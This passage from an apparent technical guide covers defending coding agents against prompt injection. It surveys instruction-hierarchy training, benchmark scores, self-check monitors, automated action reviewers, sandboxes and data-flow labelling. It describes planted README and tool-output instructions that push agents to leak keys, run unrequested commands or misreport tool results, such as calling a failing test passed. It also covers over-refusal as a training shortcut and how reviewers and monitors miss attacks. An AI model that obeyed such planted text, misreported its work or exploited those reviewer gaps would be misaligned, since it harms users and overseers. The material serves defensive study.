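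Edits to configuration files can take effect sooner. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker run commands by tricking the agent into editing a configuration file. An agent should therefore ask before it changes its own settings, startup programs or list of approved scripts, even during a task that otherwise needs no supervision.

An agent can propose edits to instruction files separately from its code changes and state what prompted each one. A reviewer can then check the source. If the agent changed a test command because the old one failed, the reviewer can run both commands. If it added a rule because a web page or an error message recommended one, the reviewer should decide whether the project wants that rule. Review takes a few minutes per edit, and some corrections will wait until somebody has time, so later agents may repeat a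 known mistake. A project can reduce the delay by letting agents keep unapproved notes in an ordinary file that the harness doesn't load automatically.

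## Training and prompting models to rank instructions by source

Reviewers can check the files in a project, but an agent also reads error messages, web pages and new issues that nobody has checked. Whether it obeys an instruction in one of them depends partly on its training. Vendors train their models to rank instructions by source, and operators can restate that ranking in the system prompt. Both measures usually help, but the benefit varies widely between models and tests.

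### How the training works

The idea of training a model on such a ranking dates from 2024, when Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI formally proposed it. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) explain in *IH-BENCHMARK* that the ranking lets developers treat prompt injection, attempts to extract a hidden system prompt, and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules) as one problem. Each can be a case of a model following a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one.

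The training usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and rewards make the better ones more likely. Developers generate conversations that contain two conflicting instructions, and the model earns a reward for following the higher-ranked one. For example, an application's developer might ask for a maths tutor that never gives away the answer, while a student asks for just the answer to an equation. The model earns the reward if it helps the student factor the equation, but not if it gives the solution.

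OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways that training a model to rank instructions can go wrong. If the instructions are complicated, the model may fail because it can't carry them out, which teaches it little about which instructions rank higher. If another language model grades the answers, it may misjudge subtle conflicts. The model being trained may also learn a shortcut, typically refusing too much, because a model that refuses everything never obeys the wrong instruction.

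OpenAI built a training set called IH-Challenge to avoid these problems. Each task pairs a simple higher-ranked instruction, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", with a lower-ranked message written to make the model break it. A short Python script checks each answer, so grading doesn't depend on another model's judgement. OpenAI also chose the tasks so that no single trick earns a high reward on all of them. A model that always refuses, for instance, would break the rule to answer only "yes" or "no".

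After training on IH-Challenge, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 95% on conflicts between developer and user instructions, up from 83%. Its score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user instructions, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer instructions. The training didn't make the model refuse more. Its over-refusal score, where higher is better, rose from 79% to 100% on IH-Challenge's own test and went from 91% to 90% on another. But its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much people liked its answers fell from 46% to 40%. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which describes the unchanged science score more accurately than these two declines.

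Most of these figures concern chat messages, but OpenAI also found that the trained model better resisted instructions in tool output on two prompt-injection tests. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) had similar results with a different training set in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They trained models to reason, before answering, about how a user's request relates to the system's instructions. Scores on conflicts rose by about 20 percentage points, and attack success rates fell by up to 20. Their training set includes requests that agree with the system's instructions as well as requests that conflict with them, which seems important because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to distrust every lower-ranked message.

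A fixed set of training conversations can't cover new attacks as they appear. *GPT‑Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a model that the company trained to attack other models while a group of defending models learned alongside it. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so giving up at the first odd sentence was a poor strategy. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and found that the model's normal abilities did not suffer.

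### How well models follow the ranking

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, running each five times. In 499 scenarios, the user asks for something that conflicts with the system prompt. In 1,824, the user makes an ordinary request, and tool output contains an instruction the user didn't authorise. The other 365 are controls with no conflict. A model passes a conflict scenario if it follows the higher-ranked requirement.

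Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4. On average, models put system instructions above user instructions 84.6% of the time and user instructions above tool output 69.6% of the time. The two scores usually rise together, but Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 92.7% on the first and only 61.2% on the second. Someone choosing a model for a coding agent should therefore look at the score for tool output, where commercial models averaged 79.3% and models with downloadable weights 55.5%. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

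In 96 of the tool-output scenarios, the model works as a coding agent in a simulated project. To do what the user asks, it has to call a tool that returns the README, which contains the unauthorised instruction. The table combines these scenarios with those from email, calendars, web pages, shopping and health support.

| What the model should preserve | Mean score | Example of an instruction it should ignore |
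|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 80.3% | Send the names of local files to an outside address |
| Limits on its actions | 77.7% | Run a command that the user didn't ask for |
| The details of a permitted action | 76.7% | Search for a different product |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 66.7% | Misreport what a tool returned |
| The user's task | 66.6% | Skip a step that the task needs |
| The form of the answer | 49.8% | Reply in another language |

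Models were better at resisting dangerous actions than changes to their answers. This may not be due to a better grasp of the ranking, because vendors also train models to avoid risky behaviour in general. McCauley and colleagues can't rule out that this training affected some scores.

Models passed only 45.4% of the time when an instruction asked them to misrepresent information from a tool. A coding agent with the same weakness could tell its user that a failing test had passed, and the user would see no unusual command or network connection as a warning.

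The controls suggest that the conflicts, rather than a lack of ability, caused most failures. Without a conflict, models passed 96.6% of the system-prompt scenarios and 98.3% of the tool-output scenarios. McCauley and colleagues also examined 10,000 cases in which a model had resisted an instruction in tool output. The model had fully or substantially completed the user's task in 95.8% of them, so models rarely passed by refusing to work.

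### How much a warning helps

McCauley and colleagues ran the tool-output scenarios with three system prompts. One had no warning, one briefly told the model to treat tool output as untrusted, and one explained prompt injection in detail. The average score rose from 63.4% with no warning to 69.3% with the brief warning and 76.2% with the detailed explanation.

Models varied widely around this average. Grok 4.20 with reasoning went from 31.0% without a warning to 88.9% with the detailed one. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same score, 31.6%, but reached only 35.2%. Operators can't tell from a model's initial score whether a warning will help, so they have to test each model.

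The results also depended on how the researchers presented the unauthorised instruction. Without a warning, the average score was 14.8 points lower for the most effective presentation than for the least effective. The detailed warning reduced this gap to 7.9 points. A warning may therefore work better against some forms of an attack than others.

The user's wording also made a small difference. Models scored 71.6% when the user described the desired result and 67.7% when the user named the tool to call. McCauley and colleagues suggest that describing the result gives the model a clearer task to return to after reading the tool output. Requests that describe the result differ from the vague requests in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which left out details of the task.

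For conflicts between the system prompt and the user, the researchers compared a plain rule with one that also told the model to reject attempts to override it. The longer rule raised the average score from 78.3% to 93.2%. The average fell to 85.0% when the model also had to give a prescribed refusal in such cases. The model now had two requirements to meet, so the lower score doesn't mean it broke the original rule more often.

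A warning can also work in one test and fail in another. The detailed warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on IH-Benchmark's tool-output scenarios from 80.4% to 98.5%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with a compromised backend, a general warning barely helped the same model. The warnings were worded differently, but the difference in attacks probably matters more. Most of IH-Benchmark's planted instructions have little to do with the user's task, whereas the backend's instructions looked like the solution to the error the agent was trying to fix.

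### When ignoring the README is wrong

In IH-Benchmark's tool-output scenarios, the model is always right to ignore the planted instruction. That makes scoring simple, but a coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. An agent that ignored every instruction in every file would resist all the attacks in such a test but couldn't set up a project from its README. The controls wouldn't expose this problem, because they measure performance on ordinary tasks with no planted instruction in the tool output, not whether the agent follows a README when the user wants it to.

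McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that a system prompt can delegate authority to a tool, such as an authenticated permission checker. They say their scenarios cover only material supplied for a task and that they don't propose one order of trust for every application.

The conflict is sharpest for instructions about the form of the answer, where models scored lowest. An email that asks the assistant to reply in another language has no authority over how the assistant answers the user. But a project's AGENTS.md may ask for commit messages in a certain language, and an agent working on that project should usually comply. A model trained to ignore all such requests in tool output would do better on the benchmark but might do worse at following project conventions.

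*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines the hierarchy in a way that avoids this problem. Like Chang and colleagues, Kariyappa and Suh treat the same text as data or as an instruction depending on what the user asked for.

They then define which instructions the model should follow. An instruction is active unless it conflicts with another instruction in the conversation that comes from a higher-ranked source. Two instructions conflict if following one would violate the other. An action also conflicts with a user's request if it goes beyond what the user authorised.

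Under this definition, the README's installation command is active when the user asks for a working setup, because no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with it. An instruction in the same README to upload the user's access keys isn't active, even if the user never mentioned keys, because uploading them goes beyond the request. The definition agrees with OpenAI's rule on delegation in most cases. But the ranking doesn't establish what the user authorised, which is often the hardest thing to determine in a coding session.

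A better test would include tool output with both instructions the agent should follow and ones it should ignore. Fu and colleagues came close to this by pairing attacks with legitimate requests, and they found that restrictions which stopped most attacks also blocked much legitimate work. But their pairs cover only runtime feedback, not READMEs or instruction files. An operator can partly fill this gap by giving the agent several ordinary tasks that depend on the project's setup steps and conventions, then checking whether it followed them.

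### Where the ranking breaks down

Kariyappa and Suh, who work at NVIDIA, separate three reasons a model may obey the wrong instruction. It may overlook or misread the relevant instruction, identify both instructions but choose the wrong one, or choose the right one in its reasoning but then give an answer that doesn't follow it. The wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

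They looked for these causes in the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each conversation started with a system instruction and ended with a conflicting user instruction, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. At each length, 541 conversations tested rules about the answer's form, such as the number of bullet points, and 1,860 tested rules about protected information or access. A program identified the failures, and a language model classified them.

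Models generally failed more often in longer conversations, especially on rules about form. When no exchanges separated the two instructions, Qwen usually recognized both but followed the wrong one. After several exchanges, it mostly failed to recall the system's instruction. This is a concern for coding agents because some sessions include hundreds of tool calls, far more than eight exchanges. Ding and colleagues also found that most models broke more rules as coding sessions grew longer.

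Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem with protected information. It often reasoned correctly but still gave the wrong answer. In one example of this kind of failure, a system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. When the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions, the model reasoned that it mustn't reveal the code, then included it in the pseudocode. Better training on which source ranks higher wouldn't fix this, because the model's reasoning already put the system prompt first.

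A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its answer, so these classifications are uncertain, but they suggest different remedies. An operator might repeat an important rule late in a long session if the model tends to lose track of it, but should check the output if the model can state the rule and still breaks it.

### Asking the model to check itself

Kariyappa and Suh noticed that a model can often recognise conflicting instructions even when it fails to handle them. In one test, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. When asked only whether the instructions conflicted, or whether its answer had broken a rule, Gemma was almost always right.

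They built two monitors that use this ability, both running on the same model as the assistant. The input monitor checks the latest message while the assistant drafts an answer. If it finds a conflict, the system discards the draft, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary. On requests without a conflict, the input monitor increased the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

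The output monitor reduced failures by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on a fixed set of conflicts about the answer's form. It was less reliable for protected information. With Claude, it often approved refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

Kariyappa and Suh then used another model as the attacker, which could read each answer and revise its message up to eight times. For GPT-5.3, the input monitor reduced the attack success rate by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. On the fixed conflicts, the output monitor had prevented 86% of the model's failures. The tasks also differed, so the attacker's ability to adapt explains only part of the drop. For Gemma, the reductions were 56% and 49%, and for Claude they were smaller.

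The input monitor had detected nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model followed the attacker's instructions despite being warned about the conflict. In those cases, a harness that stopped the agent after a detection would have been more effective than another sentence in the prompt, although it would also stop the agent after every false alarm.

Most of this study concerns messages from users, but Kariyappa and Suh also tested the monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places attacks in tool output. Both monitors reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero without affecting its ability to complete tasks. That is encouraging for coding agents, although few of these attacks worked even without a monitor.

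### Why the attacker and the number of attempts matter

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the model responds and tries something else. Models usually look safer in static tests because vendors can train them to resist known attacks and nobody revises the attacks that fail.

In OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, how safe a model looked depended heavily on the attacker. Human testers and GPT-Red both looked for ways to attack GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios, which GPT-Red hadn't seen during training. The human testers found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

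An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which a single average doesn't show.

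None of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, and the model scored 100% on IH-Benchmark's tool-output scenarios. Its results with a graphical interface show that a perfect score in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another.

### The vendors' latest figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect prompt injection. One is OpenAI's own test with automated attacks. The other uses 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from competitions earlier in the year, and covers coding, other tool use and computer use together. Digital Applied (2026) gives a coding figure for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card.

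| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, including coding | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, including coding | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's adaptive coding test | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
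| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's adaptive coding test | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |

Astra's rate is about one eighteenth of Sol's in OpenAI's own test, but only about a third in the Gray Swan test. The two tests count success differently, but that doesn't explain the gap. If the 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker it uses in its test. The Gray Swan test is probably a better guide to attacks that OpenAI didn't anticipate.

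Fable's 0.41% and Astra's 8.5% are not comparable because the attacks and tasks differ, and the percentages may also measure different things. If 0.41% is the average success rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time, or less often if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable is far more robust. The second reading requires at least 241 scenarios, since one success in a smaller set would round to more than 0.41%.

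No coding attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, while 2.09% succeeded against Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have made the attacks stronger between the two tests, so the figures don't show that its models became weaker. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, as falling between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding safety tests. The company has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed their system card in November.

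On IH-Benchmark, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning, prioritized the user over tool output in 93.0% of cases. That is a high score for a model of its size, but the benchmark used fixed attacks and didn't include Gemini.

A vendor's ranking of its own models may not hold in other tests either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna had the lowest rate, but it was the only one of five models, including Terra, that followed any of the attacks Nakibly and Babo collected from GitHub.

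The most useful figure depends on how an attacker can reach the agent. Someone who posts issues in a public repository can try repeatedly and often see the agent's replies, so an adaptive test with many attempts best matches this case. An attacker who plants an instruction in a README may get only one chance with each user and never see the result, but the README can reach thousands of users. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attack that reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 21 times.

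## Limiting what the agent can do when it misjudges a text

Training makes an agent less likely to obey a planted instruction, but some attacks still succeed, so operators also need to limit the damage when the agent is wrong. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security, to this problem. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For a coding agent, a README or an error message can be a source, and a command that uploads a file or installs a package can be a sink. A defence can therefore let the agent read the text but restrict the action.

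OpenAI doubts that filtering incoming text is enough. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that read like ordinary office correspondence about a company restructuring led ChatGPT to look up an employee's details and send them elsewhere. The attack worked in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such attacks. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system limits the refunds.

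ChatGPT has a similar limit on what it sends. If it is about to pass information from the conversation to a third party, a separate check either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

A coding agent that misjudges a text can do harm in many more ways than a chat assistant, because a shell command can do almost anything the user can. Its operator can restrict what it does with approval prompts, automated reviewers, sandboxes, limited credentials, or a system that tracks where data came from.

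### Asking a person to approve each action

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness requires the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands and network connections. The user knows what they asked for, so in principle nobody can judge better whether a command serves the request.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object to things they have read.

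Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed most of the commands even early on.

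The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. Still, developers working on their own projects would have to be several times more careful than the testers for prompts to be a dependable defence.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved every command that begins with "python". Such a rule lets the agent do almost anything, because it can run any Python program.

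### Letting another model review each action

An automated reviewer is a second model that decides whether an action may run. OpenAI added one to Codex in April 2026, and Anthropic made its own the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
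| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md | The user's messages, the agent's updates, and relevant tool calls and their output |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

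The two companies used different test cases, so the table doesn't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's 0.7% covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The reviewer missed 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though OpenAI considers most of these cases not serious enough to block.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two stages. A fast first check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real dangerous ones. A slower second check, which reasons before deciding, reviews the actions the first one flags. It reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. That is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

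In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier so that neither a planted instruction nor the agent's own reasoning can influence its decisions. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. But without it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a name in a search result or invented it. The classifier does read CLAUDE.md, which is another reason to check that file before a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex's reviewer usually sees relevant tool output, which gives it more context, but an attacker may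 have written some of that output.

Auto mode did somewhat better in later tests. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with human testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created attacks to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whole agents in 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this result is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. A more informative comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, though the sandbox, which full access turns off, may account for some of the difference.

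Automated review interrupts people far less than prompts do. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Without automated review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. Of those seven, Codex finds a safer way to continue in four and asks the user in three.

Anthropic's default rules also let the agent install packages listed in the project's dependency files but block commands that download a script and run it. Some legitimate READMEs recommend such commands. To allow one, the user generally has to name the action and what makes it risky, so a request to set up the project isn't enough. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states, such as not pushing any changes, but it can lose them when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so a firm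 limit belongs in the settings.

Neither company calls its reviewer a guarantee. OpenAI's testers could mislead Auto-review into approving a command in some cases, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts a command while it runs, whereas a reviewer judges it beforehand. The operating system enforces the restrictions on every program the command starts, even if the agent misjudged the text it read. Anthropic says a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Without network limits, a misled agent could send private files to an outsider, and without file limits, it could undo the network limits.

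Codex's sandbox is on by default, and OpenAI says its default settings turn off network access and typically confine the agent to the current workspace. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. Anthropic says commands can then write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. No websites are approved at first, and someone has to approve each new one. Even inside the working folder, commands can't change certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically.

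An operator who relies on this sandbox should check that it is running. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without sandboxing. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

The sandbox applies to shell commands but not to Claude's built-in file tools, tool servers or hooks. By default, sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including those that contain passwords and access keys. To isolate the file tools, tool servers and hooks as well, the operator has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

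Blocking all network access makes many setup steps impossible, so operators often permit a list of destinations. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a list limits where data can go, but Claude Code doesn't by default inspect what a command sends to an approved site. Anthropic therefore warns against approving broad domains such as github.com, where an attacker may also be able to receive data.

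Some ordinary tools don't work inside the sandbox. In May 2026, Anthropic listed Docker, which many projects use to run a local database, as incompatible and suggested running it outside, where it has the user's full access. Most database drivers can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an approved host, because they don't use the proxy that checks connections.

### Giving the agent fewer credentials

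Users can keep passwords and access keys out of an agent's reach. Claude Code can hide credentials from sandboxed commands or mask them. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real value only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. Claude Code protects no credentials by default, so users have to list each one. On macOS, it blocks access to a file instead of masking it, so any tool that needs the file to log in stops working.

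Masking a key prevents its theft, but if the agent follows a harmful instruction, the command it runs can still do whatever the key permits at the approved host. A key with few permissions and a short lifetime limits the damage. For the failing test in the example session, the user might create a key that can only read one test database and expires after an hour.

Such keys take time to create and can expire during a long session. A key with too few permissions can also cause confusing failures. If the test has to write to the database, a read-only key will make it fail for a new reason, and the agent may start trying to fix code that works.

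### Tracking where data came from

Sandboxes apply the same limits no matter what the agent has read. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to data and checks them before an action takes effect. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model for it in 1976. For language models, Simon Willison proposed in April 2023 that one model should plan and use tools while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text.

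Several systems from 2025 developed these ideas.

| System | What it tracks | Rule | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Where each value came from and who may receive it | One model writes the plan from the user's request, and untrusted data can't change it | Planted text can't add a step |
| FIDES | Whether data is trusted and who may read it | Important actions need trusted data, and private data may go only to permitted readers | Planted text can't trigger such an action or leak private data |
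| Progent | Which tools the agent may call, and with what arguments | A program checks every call, and a broader policy needs approval | The agent can't make a call outside the policy |

Each guarantee depends on correct labels or policies. The systems also suit some tasks better than others. *Authority Is Not a String* notes that CaMeL's designers tested it on web and email tasks rather than coding. When an agent sends an email, the harness has the recipient and the text in advance, but a shell command may start other programs and open files that its text doesn't mention.

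Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, extended FIDES's approach to the shell by observing what each command does. Every file and website has a label with two parts: whether it is trusted, and who may read its contents. A command's label combines the labels of everything it has touched:

label(command) = label(conversation) ⊔ label(files read) ⊔ label(sites contacted)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the strictest combination. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text based on both.

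FLOWSH then lets a command change a protected file only if the command's label is trusted. It lets a command send a network request if the label is trusted or if the recipient may read the data. So an agent can still send public information after reading an untrusted web page, and it can send private information if it has read only trusted text. If it has read both untrusted text and private data, the user has to approve the request. FLOWSH holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, but it checks network requests before they leave because they can't be recalled.

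Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench, running each of its 89 command-line tasks three times. In one setting, a perfect approver answered every request. In the other, nobody could approve anything, so agents could take only the actions their system permitted. They measured attacks separately on office tasks, assuming that an attacker fully controlled the model once it had read the planted text.

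| System | Tasks completed, perfect approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% | 100% |
| Sandbox with common sites allowed | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Read-only sandbox, package registries allowed | 1.9% | 0 | 2.2% | 0% |
| Labels on the conversation only | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% | 0% |
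| FLOWSH | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% | 0% |

The fourth row shows why labels need support from the shell. The system in that row treated all command output as untrusted and private, so without an approver it completed about a quarter as many tasks as the unrestricted agent. FLOWSH recovered most of this loss by observing what each command read, but its completion rate was still 16 percentage points below the unrestricted agent's.

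Some of that loss comes from the prototype rather than the labels. With a perfect approver, 21 of FLOWSH's 86 failures occurred because it stops all background programs when a command ends, so the agent couldn't keep a server running, which many projects need for their tests. FLOWSH also took 17% to 34% longer than the unrestricted agent and used 17% to 55% more tokens.

The approval figures are a best case because they come from a perfect approver, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Fewer requests leave more time for each one, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people judge FLOWSH's requests any better.

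A more serious limit for coding is that the researchers labelled Terminal-Bench's files and the package registries as trusted. A repository that the user has just downloaded from strangers shouldn't be labelled that way. The closest results to that case are for office tasks that involved both untrusted and private data. FLOWSH completed six of 27 such runs without an approver and 21 with one, but it then needed about 2.5 approvals per completed task.

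### When the plan has to come from the README

Designs that fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted text work well if the user's request contains the plan. But a request such as "Set up the project and make the failing test pass" doesn't specify which packages to install or which services to start. Those details are in the README, and CaMeL's rule doesn't allow the README to add steps to the plan.

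*Authority Is Not a String* tested a less strict version of this idea on coding tasks. Before its system, CapScope, opens any file in the repository, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. The harness then fixes the permissions for those files and commands, and each agent working on the task receives only some of them. For example, the agent that runs the tests can't edit the source code, so an instruction planted in the test output can't make it do so.

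The researchers compared CapScope with three other sets of permissions on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill file, a code comment and test output, and ran each combination three times.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
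| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the attacks used ordinary actions that would have been legitimate in another task. All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md. The coordinating agent, which requests permissions for the other agents, normally reads that file. CapScope made four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but it took more than twice as long, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions.

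In two of CapScope's seven failures, the initial prediction omitted permission to edit the file that needed repair. Setting up an unfamiliar project would probably cause more such omissions. File names can reveal which package manager a project uses, but they often don't show that it needs a compiler. The researchers acknowledge that larger tasks may need more approvals. They propose that the agent ask the user for each missing permission, but they turned approvals off in the experiment, so it doesn't show how often an agent would have to ask.

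FLOWSH suits a README better because it doesn't fix the plan in advance. Suppose an operator labels the downloaded repository as untrusted but public, and the computer's own programs as trusted and public. The agent can read the README, install packages into the project folder and copy the sample settings file without asking, since none of this involves private data or protected files. FLOWSH requests approval if following the README means adding a line to the user's shell settings, or if a step reads the user's access key and then contacts a server. A careful agent would ask in both cases anyway.

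However, the labels don't indicate whether code is good or bad. A misleading README can still cause the agent to write faulty code in the project folder, where FLOWSH permits untrusted changes. If the operator labels both the project and the package registry as trusted, as in the Terminal-Bench runs, the rules also offer little protection against a compromised package.

### The example session under three configurations

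Most developers use the controls that come with their agent. The table shows how three documented configurations handle the example session: Claude Code in Manual mode without a sandbox; Codex's default sandbox, which has no network access; and Claude Code's sandbox with a fixed list of permitted sites that contains only the project's package registry. For the two sandboxes, the table shows what happens if nobody lets a command run outside the sandbox.

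| Step | Approve everything | Sandbox without network | Sandbox with an allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the README and source code | Works | Works | Works |
| Install the listed packages | Works if approved | Fails, unless they are already on the computer | Works if everything comes from the registry |
| Copy the sample settings file | Works if approved | Works | Works |
| Install a compiler for the whole system | Works if approved | Fails | Fails |
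| Add a line to the user's shell settings | Works if approved | Fails | Fails |
| Run tests that need no network | Works if approved | Works | Works |
| Connect to a hosted test database | Works if approved | Fails | Fails, and usually would even if the list included the host |
| What a mistaken command could still reach | Everything the user can reach | The project's files, but nothing online | The project's files, any readable private files and the registry |

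In the first configuration, every legitimate step can succeed, but so can any harmful step the user approves by mistake. The user might see dozens of approval prompts, and the dangerous one may look much like the rest.

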